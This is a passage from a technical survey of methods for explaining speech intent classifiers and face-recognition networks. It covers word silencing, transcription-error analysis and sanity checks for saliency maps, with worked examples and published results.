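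Retraining three heads gives the best results in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy in English. "Three heads" is misleading, though, because Wang and colleagues changed heads 1, 6 and 11 in every decoder layer, or 96 of the 640 self-attention heads. Heads that share a number in different layers have no special connection. Masking heads 1 and 11 together also left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone. The team chose the heads by testing on the same noise clips as in the table, so the reported hallucination rates may be somewhat too low.

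Aparin and colleagues take the success of steering as a sign that hallucinations are already present in the encoder's activations and aren't only a fault of the decoder. Their classifier supports the claim about the activations, since it can partly predict from them which clips will get past the filter. The steering result is weaker evidence, because a decoder that generates text from noise would also produce less if its input were changed to resemble silence. Wang and colleagues got a similar reduction by changing only the decoder. Hallucinations can therefore be reduced by intervening on either the encoder's activations or the decoder, but neither experiment shows where they begin.

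## Explaining an intent classifier's label

An investigator can find out which words in a command led an intent classifier to its label by removing words and measuring how the label's probability changes. This is done by deleting text if the classifier takes a transcript as input, or by locating each word in the recording and silencing it if the classifier is a network that maps audio straight to an intent.

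### Deleting words from a transcript

The simplest procedure is to run the classifier again with one word deleted, note how much the probability of the originally chosen intent drops, and repeat this for each word in the sentence. Replacing the word with an unrelated one instead keeps the sentence at its normal length, but the new word may add its own meaning.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, deleted words from Portuguese and English requests to voice assistants. They tested Laya, an open model that chooses among options written in words, and gave it five possible intents per request. Laya labelled a Portuguese request for the time difference between California and New York as a time conversion, with a probability of 0.997. Deleting the word "horária" (roughly "time") lowered that probability by 0.995.

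Running the classifier on an empty text can also help explain a label. After further training on Portuguese requests, Laya chose the right intent 42% of the time when given no words, compared with 20% for guessing. It had probably learned which intents were common in its training data. If an empty text gets the same label as the request, the label may partly reflect the training data, an influence that word scores can't show.

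### Silencing words in a recording

For the direct route, Pastor and colleagues silence one word at a time, using WhisperX, a version of Whisper that finds when each word starts and ends. The relevance of word i to label k is

r_i = p(k | x) − p(k | x with word i silenced)

where x is the original recording. The intent network never sees the transcript, which serves only to find and name the segments. These are the scores for every word of "Turn up the bedroom heat", which the network labelled correctly:

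| Label | "Turn" | "up" | "the" | "bedroom" | "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The highest score in each row belongs to the word a person would expect. But "the" scores slightly higher than "Turn" for "increase", although "the" carries no information about the direction. Silencing "the" may have clipped the end of "up", or the sudden silence may have disturbed the network. Silencing an equally long pause would help to distinguish these explanations, but Pastor and colleagues don't silence pauses because they assume pauses have no effect.

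The score of 0.550 for "heat" is how much the probability of the object "heat" fell when the word was silenced. If that probability started near 1, it was still about 0.45 without the word. The network may have used the other words to predict the object. In Fluent Speech Commands, people turn up only the heat or the volume, and only the heat commands name a room.

Averaging each word's scores over the whole test set can reveal faults that don't show up in a single command. "Pause" correctly supported the action "deactivate", but it also supported "decrease", which a developer would want to investigate.

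### Changing how the command sounds

Pastor and colleagues also test whether the label depends on how someone speaks or on the recording conditions. They change the recording's duration to between 55% and 145% of the original, shift its pitch by up to five semitones, add white noise at 11 levels, or add the echo of five simulated rooms. The score for each kind of change is the average drop over its t versions:

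r = (1/t) Σ_i [ p(k | x) − p(k | x_i) ]

where x_i is the ith altered recording. For the same command, the scores are:

| Label | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Echo | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

These averages depend heavily on which altered versions of the recording they include. Eight of the 11 noise levels are severe, with the speech at most 7.5 decibels louder than the noise, so a high noise score doesn't mean that ordinary background noise would cause problems. In the 2023 version of the paper, Pastor and colleagues gave identical word scores for this command, but a noise score of 0.86 for "heat" instead of 0.29. Raising the pitch had no effect on "bedroom" in that version, compared with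 a score of 0.33 in the later one. The two versions of the paper presumably used different ranges of changes.

Plotting the drop at each level is more informative. Pitch shifts changed a label only when they reached three semitones or more, and speed changes did so only when the command played at about twice its normal rate. Pastor and colleagues suspect that the opening words were hard to make out at that speed. If so, the drop shows that the network needs intelligible words, not that it uses speaking speed as a clue to the intent.

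Tone matters more when the label is an emotion. In one recording from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, a speaker laughs while saying "It's really romantic", and the network labels the speaker "happy" with a probability of 0.95. Lowering the pitch by half a semitone cut this probability to 0.33, and lowering it by five semitones cut the probability to 0.02. But half a semitone changes the pitch by only about 3%, so artifacts from the pitch-shifting software may account for some of the drop. Shifting the pitch down and back up would test this, because it restores the pitch but leaves the artifacts.

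Large audio-language models may rely much less on tone than on words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested six of them on emotion recognition and found that they used mainly the words. When the words were neutral, the models tended to answer "neutral" whatever the voice sounded like.

### How well the word scores hold up

Pastor and colleagues tested their word scores in two ways. They silenced the top-ranked words and averaged the drop in the label's probability, which should be large if the scores are accurate. They also silenced all the other words, which should cause only a small drop. They compared two methods of scoring words. The first silences one word at a time. The second, LIME, silences 1,000 random sets of words per recording and fits a simple formula to the results. ITALIC is a set of Italian commands with 60 intents.

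| Label | Silence top words: one at a time | LIME | Random | Keep top words: one at a time | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, action | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Fluent Speech Commands, object | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Fluent Speech Commands, location | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| ITALIC, intent | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
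| IEMOCAP, emotion | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Both methods clearly beat random scores, and LIME is usually a little better. The top words are least sufficient for emotion, as one would expect if part of the evidence is in the voice. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the tests somewhat favour their methods, because both the explanations and the tests work by silencing words.

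They also asked 35 people with some knowledge of machine learning how plausible the explanations were. The average rating was 3.13 out of 4 for Fluent Speech Commands and 3.37 for ITALIC. Everyone preferred the explanations to random scores, but that is an easy test to pass. The ratings also measure only how well an explanation matches people's expectations, and most people would expect "up" to matter for "increase" whether or not the network used it.

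A stricter test is whether the scores stay similar when the model is retrained. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained the same speech network nine times from different random starts and compared the highest-scoring 20% of each explanation. On Fluent Speech Commands, the networks were at least 99.7% accurate on every slot. Explanations that scored short slices of audio mostly agreed poorly, with an overlap below 0.6, and adding up the scores within each word didn't help. Explanations made by silencing whole words, as Pastor and colleagues do, agreed much better.

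Explanations were less consistent for location than for action or object, and Shen and colleagues think redundant cues may be the reason. When either of two words is enough to determine the label, two networks can reach it from different words, so poor agreement doesn't always mean the explanation method is flawed.

### Words that work together or replace each other

Removing one word at a time gives misleading scores when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a classifier gives "don't turn on the lights" the label "keep off", with these invented probabilities:

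| Words kept, besides "turn" and "the lights" | Probability of "keep off" |
|---|---|
| "don't" and "on" | 0.90 |
| "don't" only | 0.20 |
| "on" only | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Deleting "don't" lowers the probability by 0.88 and deleting "on" lowers it by 0.70. A reader would conclude that "on" is strong evidence for keeping the lights off. But without "don't", adding "on" lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.02. The two words support the label only as a pair, which a separate score for each cannot show. Their interaction is

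I = p(both) − p(first only) − p(second only) + p(neither)

which is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.78. A positive value means that the words do more together than their separate effects would suggest.

Suppose the speaker stammers and says "don't, don't turn on the lights". The probability might be 0.90 with both copies of "don't", 0.89 with only one, and 0.02 with neither. Deleting one copy at a time gives each a score of 0.01, so the most important word in the command appears not to matter. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.89 − 0.89 + 0.02 = −0.86. A large negative interaction means that the words can replace each other.

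This also happens with real classifiers. In an example from Brom and Weigang, Laya labelled a request for notifications about calendar events with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the label. High confidence did not reliably indicate that word scores would be informative, because its correlation with their quality was weak and changed sign between model versions.

For short commands, trying every combination of words is practical. Brom and Weigang split longer requests into eight pieces, so no request needed more than 256 runs, and a typical one needed 64. Scores for single words and pairs accounted for 86% to 93% of the variation between combinations in a typical request, so larger groups seldom need separate scores. They used the same runs to compute each word's Shapley value, its average effect over all combinations of the other words. In the example above, this is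 0.49 for "don't" and 0.31 for "on". Shapley values ranked words better than deleting one word at a time did, but both Shapley values and LIME give only one number per word, so showing that two words depend on each other requires a score for the pair.

To check whether pair scores find real redundancy, Brom and Weigang trained Laya on requests containing invented words, two of which interchangeably signaled the same intent. An interaction score averaged over the other words identified the redundancy with an F1 score of 0.90. They couldn't run an equally good test for words that work only together, like "don't" and "on", because the model did not learn those rules cleanly enough to provide a known answer.

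Models such as Laya also let the developer change the list of possible labels. When Brom and Weigang replaced three of the five labels, the chosen label or the runner-up changed for roughly three-quarters of the requests. An explanation of why the model chose one label over another should therefore be recomputed whenever the list changes.

### When the recogniser misheard the command

Word scores for a transcript can be accurate without showing the cause of an error. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says "Heat down" over background chatter. Whisper transcribes this as "Feet down", and a language model turns it into a command to deactivate the object "feet". Deleting "feet" would probably change the object, so the explanation would correctly mark it as the important word and would look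 reasonable to anyone who hadn't heard the recording.

Running the classifier on the correct transcript shows where the error came from. If the label is now right, the recogniser's mistake caused the error. If the label is still wrong, the classifier fails even with the right words, and the recogniser may also have made mistakes. Both transcripts should use the same punctuation and capital letters, because differences in formatting may change the label. Someone usually has to listen to the recording to write the correct transcript, because a second recogniser could get the same word wrong.

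Choi and colleagues ran this check on whole test sets, using Whisper large-v3 followed by a language model with 7 billion parameters. SLURP is a broader collection of home-assistant requests, and in the last column the background chatter is as loud as the speaker:

| Test set | Correct transcript | Whisper, clean speech | Whisper, loud chatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, all slots | 100% | 98.3% | 60.2% |
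| SLURP, intent | 91.2% | 82.0% | 26.1% |

On Fluent Speech Commands, every error came from the recogniser. On SLURP, the system got 18% of the clean requests wrong, and the classifier alone would have got about 9% wrong, so each part accounts for roughly half of the errors. (This is a net figure, since a mishearing can occasionally turn a wrong label into a right one.)

The choice of speech recogniser can matter more than anything in the classifier. *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (Avila, Rezagholizadeh and Xing, 2023) reports results on Fluent Speech Commands for a text classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier's F1 score was 100% on correct transcripts, 96.5% on transcripts from Google's recogniser and 50.1% on transcripts from the open recogniser Sphinx.

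Only some misheard words affect the label. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) found that language models tolerate some transcription errors and that the type of error matters. For spoken requests that call a software function, *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) identifies misheard names and numbers as the main problem. An investigator can find the harmful error in a particular transcript by restoring the correct words one at a time. In an example from Choi and colleagues, Whisper transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately", and the system changed a privacy setting. Restoring only "brightness" would show whether that word was enough to fix the command.

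### Language models that hear the command or explain themselves

A direct network like the one Lugosch and colleagues built accepts only audio, so the nearest substitute for a corrected transcript is a clear recording of the same words. Speech language models accept text as well as audio, so they can be tested with the corrected transcript itself. Choi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter speech model got 91.6% of SLURP intents right from text and 86.0% from clean speech. Given a recording with background chatter, a smaller version turned a request for rap music into one for rock, although Whisper transcribed the same recording correctly.

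Some speech language models behave much like a speech recogniser followed by a text model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared one called Ultravox with a pipeline of Whisper and the same underlying language model. When both put a spoken news item in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the error came from classification. In sentiment classification, 66% of the shared errors involved a transcription error, since losing one "not" can reverse the label. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed with its matching pipeline less often, so an investigator can't assume that every speech model works this way.

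A language model can also explain its choice of intent in words. According to *IDALC* (2025), such models mostly explain the output as a whole and don't show the detailed reasoning behind it. An explanation is easier to check if the model names a small edit that would change its label, such as replacing "on" with "off". In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for such edits in sentiment and inference tasks. The larger models were much more likely to suggest edits that changed their own answers, but the edits were not reliable enough to trust without checking. For intents, an edit can be checked in one run by giving the model the edited command and seeing whether the label changes.

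## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An inspector can check an edited command by running the model on it once. A saliency map is harder to check because it ranks thousands of pixels or spectrogram cells, and nobody knows the correct ranking. Researchers have therefore devised tests that a faithful map should pass. Some bad maps also pass each test, so an inspector needs several. It makes sense to start with the tests that rule out useless methods and end with those that need specially prepared photographs.

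### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that always highlights the middle of the face looks convincing for almost any match, even if it has nothing to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. If a network's map hardly changes, the map can't depend much on what the network learned.

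They randomised either the whole network, layer after layer, or a single layer at a time. To compare the two maps, an inspector can use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Here d_i is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps and n is the number of pixels. The result is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two other measures from the original work and describes a variant that retrains the network on shuffled labels instead of scrambling its weights.

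A method passes if the similarity falls sharply once every layer is random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, fails. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it essentially an edge detector and treats the test as a minimum requirement that even a naive method should meet. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights.

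Lu and colleagues ran the test on CorrRISE and judged by eye that its maps for a scrambled face network were meaningless. CorrRISE was almost certain to pass, because it builds its maps entirely from the network's scores. The test is more useful for gradient and attention methods. A scrambled speech recogniser won't produce the same words as the original, so the inspector should keep the original transcript fixed and map the probabilities of its tokens.

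Passing proves little, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets nearly the best possible result. One of the usual measures is structural similarity, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

SSIM = [ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

Here μ and σ² are the averages and variances, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, which makes the second fraction tiny. The test therefore favours noisy gradient maps over smooth ones, whether or not the noisy maps are more faithful.

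A faithful map may also stay partly the same when a model's layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised only the later layers of an image network, and the maps still left a lake and a lawn unmarked. If the untouched early layers don't respond to the water's surface, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In networks with shortcuts around each layer, randomising one layer may hardly change the output. An inspector should therefore confirm that the output has changed before concluding that a method has failed the test.

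Whether a method passes can also depend on how its maps are processed and on the task. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed when the testers dropped the plus and minus signs from its maps, but passed when they kept them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes image tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation do equally well, so a method that failed on photographs of animals may be worth retesting on faces.

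### Deleting and inserting what the map ranks highest

The next test is the deletion and insertion used in the earlier comparisons of face maps. For deletion, the inspector records the score s_k after removing the top-ranked fraction p_k of the pixels, and computes the area under the curve:

area = Σ_k (p_k − p_(k−1)) · (s_(k−1) + s_k) / 2

Some invented similarity scores show how this works:

| Order of removal | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
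|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Map B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.425 |

Map A passes the deletion test because its area is clearly smaller than that of a random order. Map B is worse than random, which would be easy to miss without the middle row. For insertion, a larger area is better. A map should beat random on both tests, because it can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, xSSAB beat random on deletion but barely did on insertion.

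Lu and colleagues instead track accuracy over a whole test set, masking the same percentage of every photograph at each step. For gallery searches, they measure accuracy as the share of searches that rank the right person first or in the top five. These tests measure a method's average performance, so they can't show whether the map of one disputed match is right. To check that map, the inspector needs the curve of that pair's own score.

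The results are easy to misread because papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. The area over the curve is the starting score minus the area under it. This is 0.80 − 0.225 = 0.575 for map A and 0.375 for map B, so the better map scores higher. Higher is also better for SPES, because it tracks a rising word error rate. *Listening with Attention* reports an "area over the perturbation curve" for which lower is better, although its printed formula measures the drop in a token's log-probability, which should be larger for a better map.

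Rescaling can also make scores misleading. If three methods score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, stretching the results to fill the range from 0 to 1 turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1. The order stays the same, but a trivial difference now looks large, and adding a fourth, much worse method would shrink it again. Scores rescaled within one paper, like those for LEAF-X, therefore can't be compared with another paper's.

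### When the score falls because the input is strange

A deeper problem with deletion is that a face with black squares on it is unlike anything in most training sets. Its score may fall because the network has lost evidence or because it is reacting to the squares, and the deletion curve doesn't separate the two effects. Unfamiliar inputs can also raise scores. Lu and colleagues, for example, saw a system match pairs of masked faces that belonged to different people. In audio, a sudden silence creates an abrupt onset that a recogniser may mistake for a consonant.

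A control mask gives a rough estimate of how much of a score drop comes from masking itself. If covering the eyes lowers a similarity score by 0.08, and covering an equal area of forehead lowers it by 0.05, only 0.03 of the drop is specific to the eyes. This subtracts slightly too much, because the forehead also carries some evidence, but it is much better than attributing all 0.08 to the eyes. For speech, the equivalent control is to silence a pause as long as the masked segment.

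Researchers have also tried to make the altered inputs less strange. Binder and colleagues take their replacement patches from a blurred copy of the same photograph. ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This avoids hard edges and blurs the outline of the hole, which can give information away. For example, a network can still detect glasses from a hole shaped like them. Zhang and Günther note that ROAD makes removal tests more reliable without retraining the model. Avoiding retraining is an advantage because a retrained model is different from the one under inspection.

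ROAD still produces unnatural images outside the training data, such as a face with smooth skin where the eyes should be. A network that handles blur well may also recover some of the information the fill was meant to remove. If a map beats a random one in all three tests, using black squares, a blurred fill and ROAD, its success is unlikely to come from any one fill method.

### Harmless changes

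A small shift in brightness, or a little background hiss, shouldn't redraw the map if the model's output stays the same. Writing φ(x) for the map of input x, and x_1 to x_m for slightly altered copies, the stability is

stability = (1/m) Σ_i corr( φ(x), φ(x_i) )

where corr can be Spearman's correlation again. *Listening with Attention* uses mild noise and small shifts in time. After a time shift, the inspector has to move the map back by the same amount before comparing, or a perfect map will look unstable.

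The test should require maps of the altered copies to agree with the original map far more closely than maps of other people do. A fixed pass mark such as 0.9 is too easy to meet for faces, because maps of different people already resemble one another. Software aligns every photograph in the same way, and most maps highlight the eyes and nose.

This test catches noisy maps that pass the scrambling test, because they change with every small alteration to the input. It misses bad maps that are stable, such as one that always highlights the middle of the face, and only scrambling the weights exposes those. An unstable map may also be accurate, if the network itself switched cues when the input barely changed. Covering each cue in both versions of the input and checking the score would show whether it did.

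### Infidelity

Deletion only tests the order of the pixels. Infidelity tests the sizes of their values, by asking whether a map predicts how far the score will fall under many random masks M:

infidelity = average over M of ( Σ_(i hidden by M) φ_i − [ s(x) − s(x with M) ] )²

The sum is the drop the map predicts, and the square brackets hold the actual drop. Suppose a map gives the eyes 0.08 and the nose 0.04, and covering either one lowers the score by exactly that much. The map then predicts a drop of 0.12 when both are covered, but the actual drop is 0.18. The squared errors are 0, 0 and 0.0036, so the infidelity, which is their mean, is 0.0012.

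That number is only meaningful when compared with the score of a blank map, which predicts no drop. A map that does no better than the blank one fails the test, even if it looks good. On the same three masks, the blank map would score 0.0135. The real map's error is about 91% lower, so it clearly passes.

Many maps aren't in units of score. CorrRISE gives correlations and FAME gives changes in brightness, so the inspector should first multiply each map by the single constant that best fits the drops in score. Otherwise a method can do worse on the test just because of its units. Results for different models aren't comparable. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that random weights make a network less smooth, which raises both the noise in its gradients and the infidelity score.

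A map that gives each part of the input a separate value cannot get a perfect infidelity score when the parts interact. In the example, the missing 0.06 arises because the eyes and nose can substitute for each other, so it cannot be assigned to either alone. A poor score may therefore mean that the explanation needs values for pairs of parts. Infidelity also relies on masks, so it too can test the model on unnatural inputs.

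### The inpainting game

All these tests would be unnecessary if we knew which part of the face the network had used. Williford and colleagues made pairs of images for which this is known. They used software to repaint one region of a person's face, such as the nose, so that the network identifies the result as a different person. The two images are identical outside that region, so only that region can distinguish them.

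They did this for eight regions, including the eyebrows, the mouth and each half of the face, in 561 photographs of 95 people. In each round the explanation method receives a query image, a second photograph of the same person, and that second photograph's double. It has to map what makes the query image more like the person than the double. The testers keep a repainted version of the query image hidden, and proceed as follows:

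1. Mark every pixel whose value in the map is above a cutoff.
2. Replace the marked pixels in the query image with those from its hidden double.
3. Check whether the network now takes the mixture for the double.
4. Lower the cutoff and repeat.

They also count false alarms, meaning marked pixels outside the repainted region. The pixels marked by a good map change the identity with few false alarms. They don't use the easier measure of how much of the repainted region the map covers, because some parts of a nose may matter far more than others, and a map shouldn't lose marks for leaving out the rest.

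Most doubles turned out to be unusable because the network didn't see them as a different person. For a network called ResNet-101, only 543 of 3,648 combinations survived. The table shows how often the mixture changed identity when the map had marked 1% or 5% of the unaltered pixels by mistake:

| Method | ResNet-101, 1% | ResNet-101, 5% | LightCNN, 1% | LightCNN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 44% | 82% | 20% | 59% |
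| Subtree EBP | 27% | 79% | 25% | 64% |
| EBP | 14% | 63% | 3% | 31% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13% | 45% | 12% | 53% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 17% | 58% | 14% | 56% |

Excitation backpropagation (EBP) traces the output back through positive weights only. The contrastive versions remove what two identities have in common, and subtree EBP starts from the internal units that most affect the choice between the two people. DISE hides two small patches at a time, mostly in places where EBP assigns high importance. Williford and colleagues developed both DISE and subtree EBP.

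A random map would mark only 5% of the repainted region by the time it had marked 5% of the rest, which would rarely be enough to change the identity. Every method does better than that, but the best one depends on the network and the region. For repainted eyebrows in ResNet-101, at 1% false alarms, DISE succeeded 72% of the time and subtree EBP 7%. Williford and colleagues think that the network doesn't represent eyebrows separately from eyes, and that a method that reads its internal units therefore can't separate them either.

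The game has weaknesses. Williford and colleagues chose DISE's blurred fill because it did better in this same game, so DISE's score may be slightly too high. Repainting can also leave faint traces that a network detects. Finally, the game tests only how well a method explains why a face matches one person and not the double, so a method that does well may still be poor at explaining an ordinary match between two photographs.

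### Patch-LFW

Huber and colleagues planted evidence more crudely, but in ordinary pairs of photographs. Patch-LFW takes pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and pastes 27 squares of 16 by 16 pixels at random places on one photograph, covering roughly 40% of it after overlaps. In matching pairs the squares come from a different person, and in non-matching pairs they come from the other photograph. An ArcFace network with a 0.5% error rate on the original pairs wrongly accepted 66% of the altered non-matching pairs and wrongly rejected 61% of the altered matching pairs.

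The test then tries to undo the damage. If the network declares a match, the testers take the pixels that the map ranks as most similar and restore the original photograph there, 5% at a time. If it declares a non-match, they start with the least similar pixels. A map that finds the planted squares brings the errors down quickly. These are the areas under the two error curves for ArcFace, which can apparently be read as the average error rate in percent over the whole process (lower is better):

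| Map | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| xFace, three versions | 4.6 to 6.9 | 5.3 to 7.8 |
| xSSAB | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| xCos, weight map | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Random | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| xCos, similarity map | 15.3 | 18.7 |

xCos adds a trained module that scores the face patch by patch. Its similarity map did worse than random, even though a map of patch similarities sounds like exactly what the test requires. This is a good argument for always including a random map.

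The squares have hard edges, so a plain edge detector might find many of them without using the network. Passing Patch-LFW is therefore convincing only if the method has also passed the scrambling test. The inpainting game is less prone to this problem because its edits are meant to blend in.

No equally good equivalent is widely used for speech. The phoneme test relies on where linguists heard a sound, which may not be the part of the audio the recogniser used. An inspector could create a closer equivalent by recording "turn up the heat" and splicing "lights" over the last word. Only the spliced stretch differs between the two recordings, so a map explaining the change in intent should highlight it.

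### What no map of this kind can guarantee

Passing every test on a few hundred examples still doesn't guarantee that the next map will be right. For one large family of methods, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no general guarantee is possible. The family has two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

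Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[ f(X) ]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, the attribution for each feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

An attribution map can satisfy completeness and still fail to show how a model responds to its input. Suppose a similarity score depends only on the brightness b of the eye region, and the baseline is black, b = 0. Two networks both give 0.41 at b = 0 and at the photograph's own brightness, b = 0.5. Around 0.5, brightening the eyes raises the first network's score and lowers the second's. For each network, completeness requires the attribution to b to equal the difference between the scores at b = 0.5 and b = 0, which is 0.41 − 0.41 = 0. The two maps are therefore identical, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the zero that brightness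 doesn't matter.

The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. Take any two ways in which the model might behave near x, and any rule for choosing between them on the basis of the map. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of not reporting that behaviour when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better trade-off.

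The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that every such map is wrong. Maps might be more reliable on trained networks than on the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output reacted to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly all cases. Plain gradients, a smoothed version of them, and LIME were also close to guessing on the three image datasets. However, each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the experiments don't show that a map is equally useless for comparing larger regions, such as the eyes and the mouth.

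The theorem doesn't cover CorrRISE and SPES because their values don't add up in the required way. It doesn't cover gradients either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients perfectly identify whether the output reacts to a sufficiently small change in a feature. All of these methods may still be unreliable for larger changes.

Direct testing remains possible. To find out whether a feature affects the output, change it at random n times within a range δ and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, the test never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

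1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For changes of up to 5%, an effect of 1% and L = 1, five runs on one feature give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features. Testing ten pixels together takes about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%, as many as SPES needs for its audio maps. An inspector therefore can't prove in a few runs that nothing about a watermark affects a match, but can find out in a single run whether covering the watermark overturns that match.

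Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which the proof checker Lean has verified. When two features carry the same information, retraining can produce equally good models that rely on one or the other. No ranking can then be true to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed with retraining. Averaging over 25 or more models steadies the result, at the price of reporting ties. (They describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. In fact SHAP has both, and the proof concerns what such methods can't tell a user.)

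This theorem is less worrying for an inspector with one installed network, because a map can still be true of that network. The map may stop being true when the vendor retrains the network, so an explanation should include the network version it applies to.

### When methods and tests disagree

Different methods often highlight different parts of the same face. In one gallery search shown by Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE and xFace attributed the top match to the nose and beard, FGGB to the nose, and xSSAB mostly to the eyebrows. Yet over the whole collection, the deletion scores of these four methods ranged only from 14.3 to 15.2, so methods that give quite different explanations can evidently score almost the same.

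Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because the beard or the eyebrows alone may be enough for the match. The inspector can test this by covering the beard, then the eyebrows, then both. If covering the eyebrows makes no difference even when the beard is hidden, xSSAB's map is misleading for this match.

Different tests can also rank the same methods differently. Guided backpropagation did badly when Binder and colleagues scrambled the model's weights, but it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image. They conclude that scrambling shouldn't be used to rank methods, which seems right. It can screen out bad methods, and the other tests can rank the rest. A method that is barely sensitive to the weights may still do well when parts of the image are covered, because the edges of an object in a photograph often coincide with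 the evidence the model uses.

### How much a passed test entitles anyone to say

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out which conclusions each kind of evidence supports, drawing on decades of similar reasoning mistakes in brain research. They make the familiar point that a probe can't show what the model uses, and stress that even an intervention shows only that a part matters, not what it does.

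Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing evidently disturbs other regions too, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. In neural networks, switching off a part can instead understate its contribution. When researchers switch off an attention head, later parts of the network sometimes compensate, so the head looks less important than it was.

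By this standard, if a saliency map of a face passes a deletion test, it supports a claim such as "covering this region with this fill lowers the score", but not "the network compares the shape of the eyes". Supporting the second claim would require confirming a prediction that other explanations don't make, for example that changing the shape of the eyes lowers the score but changing their colour doesn't.

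Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and propose that experts verify the outputs of opaque models instead of trying to explain the models after the fact. They argue that an explanation is a second, simpler model, and that if it matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque. In practice, on their account, the explanation is either unfaithful or cannot be shown to be faithful.

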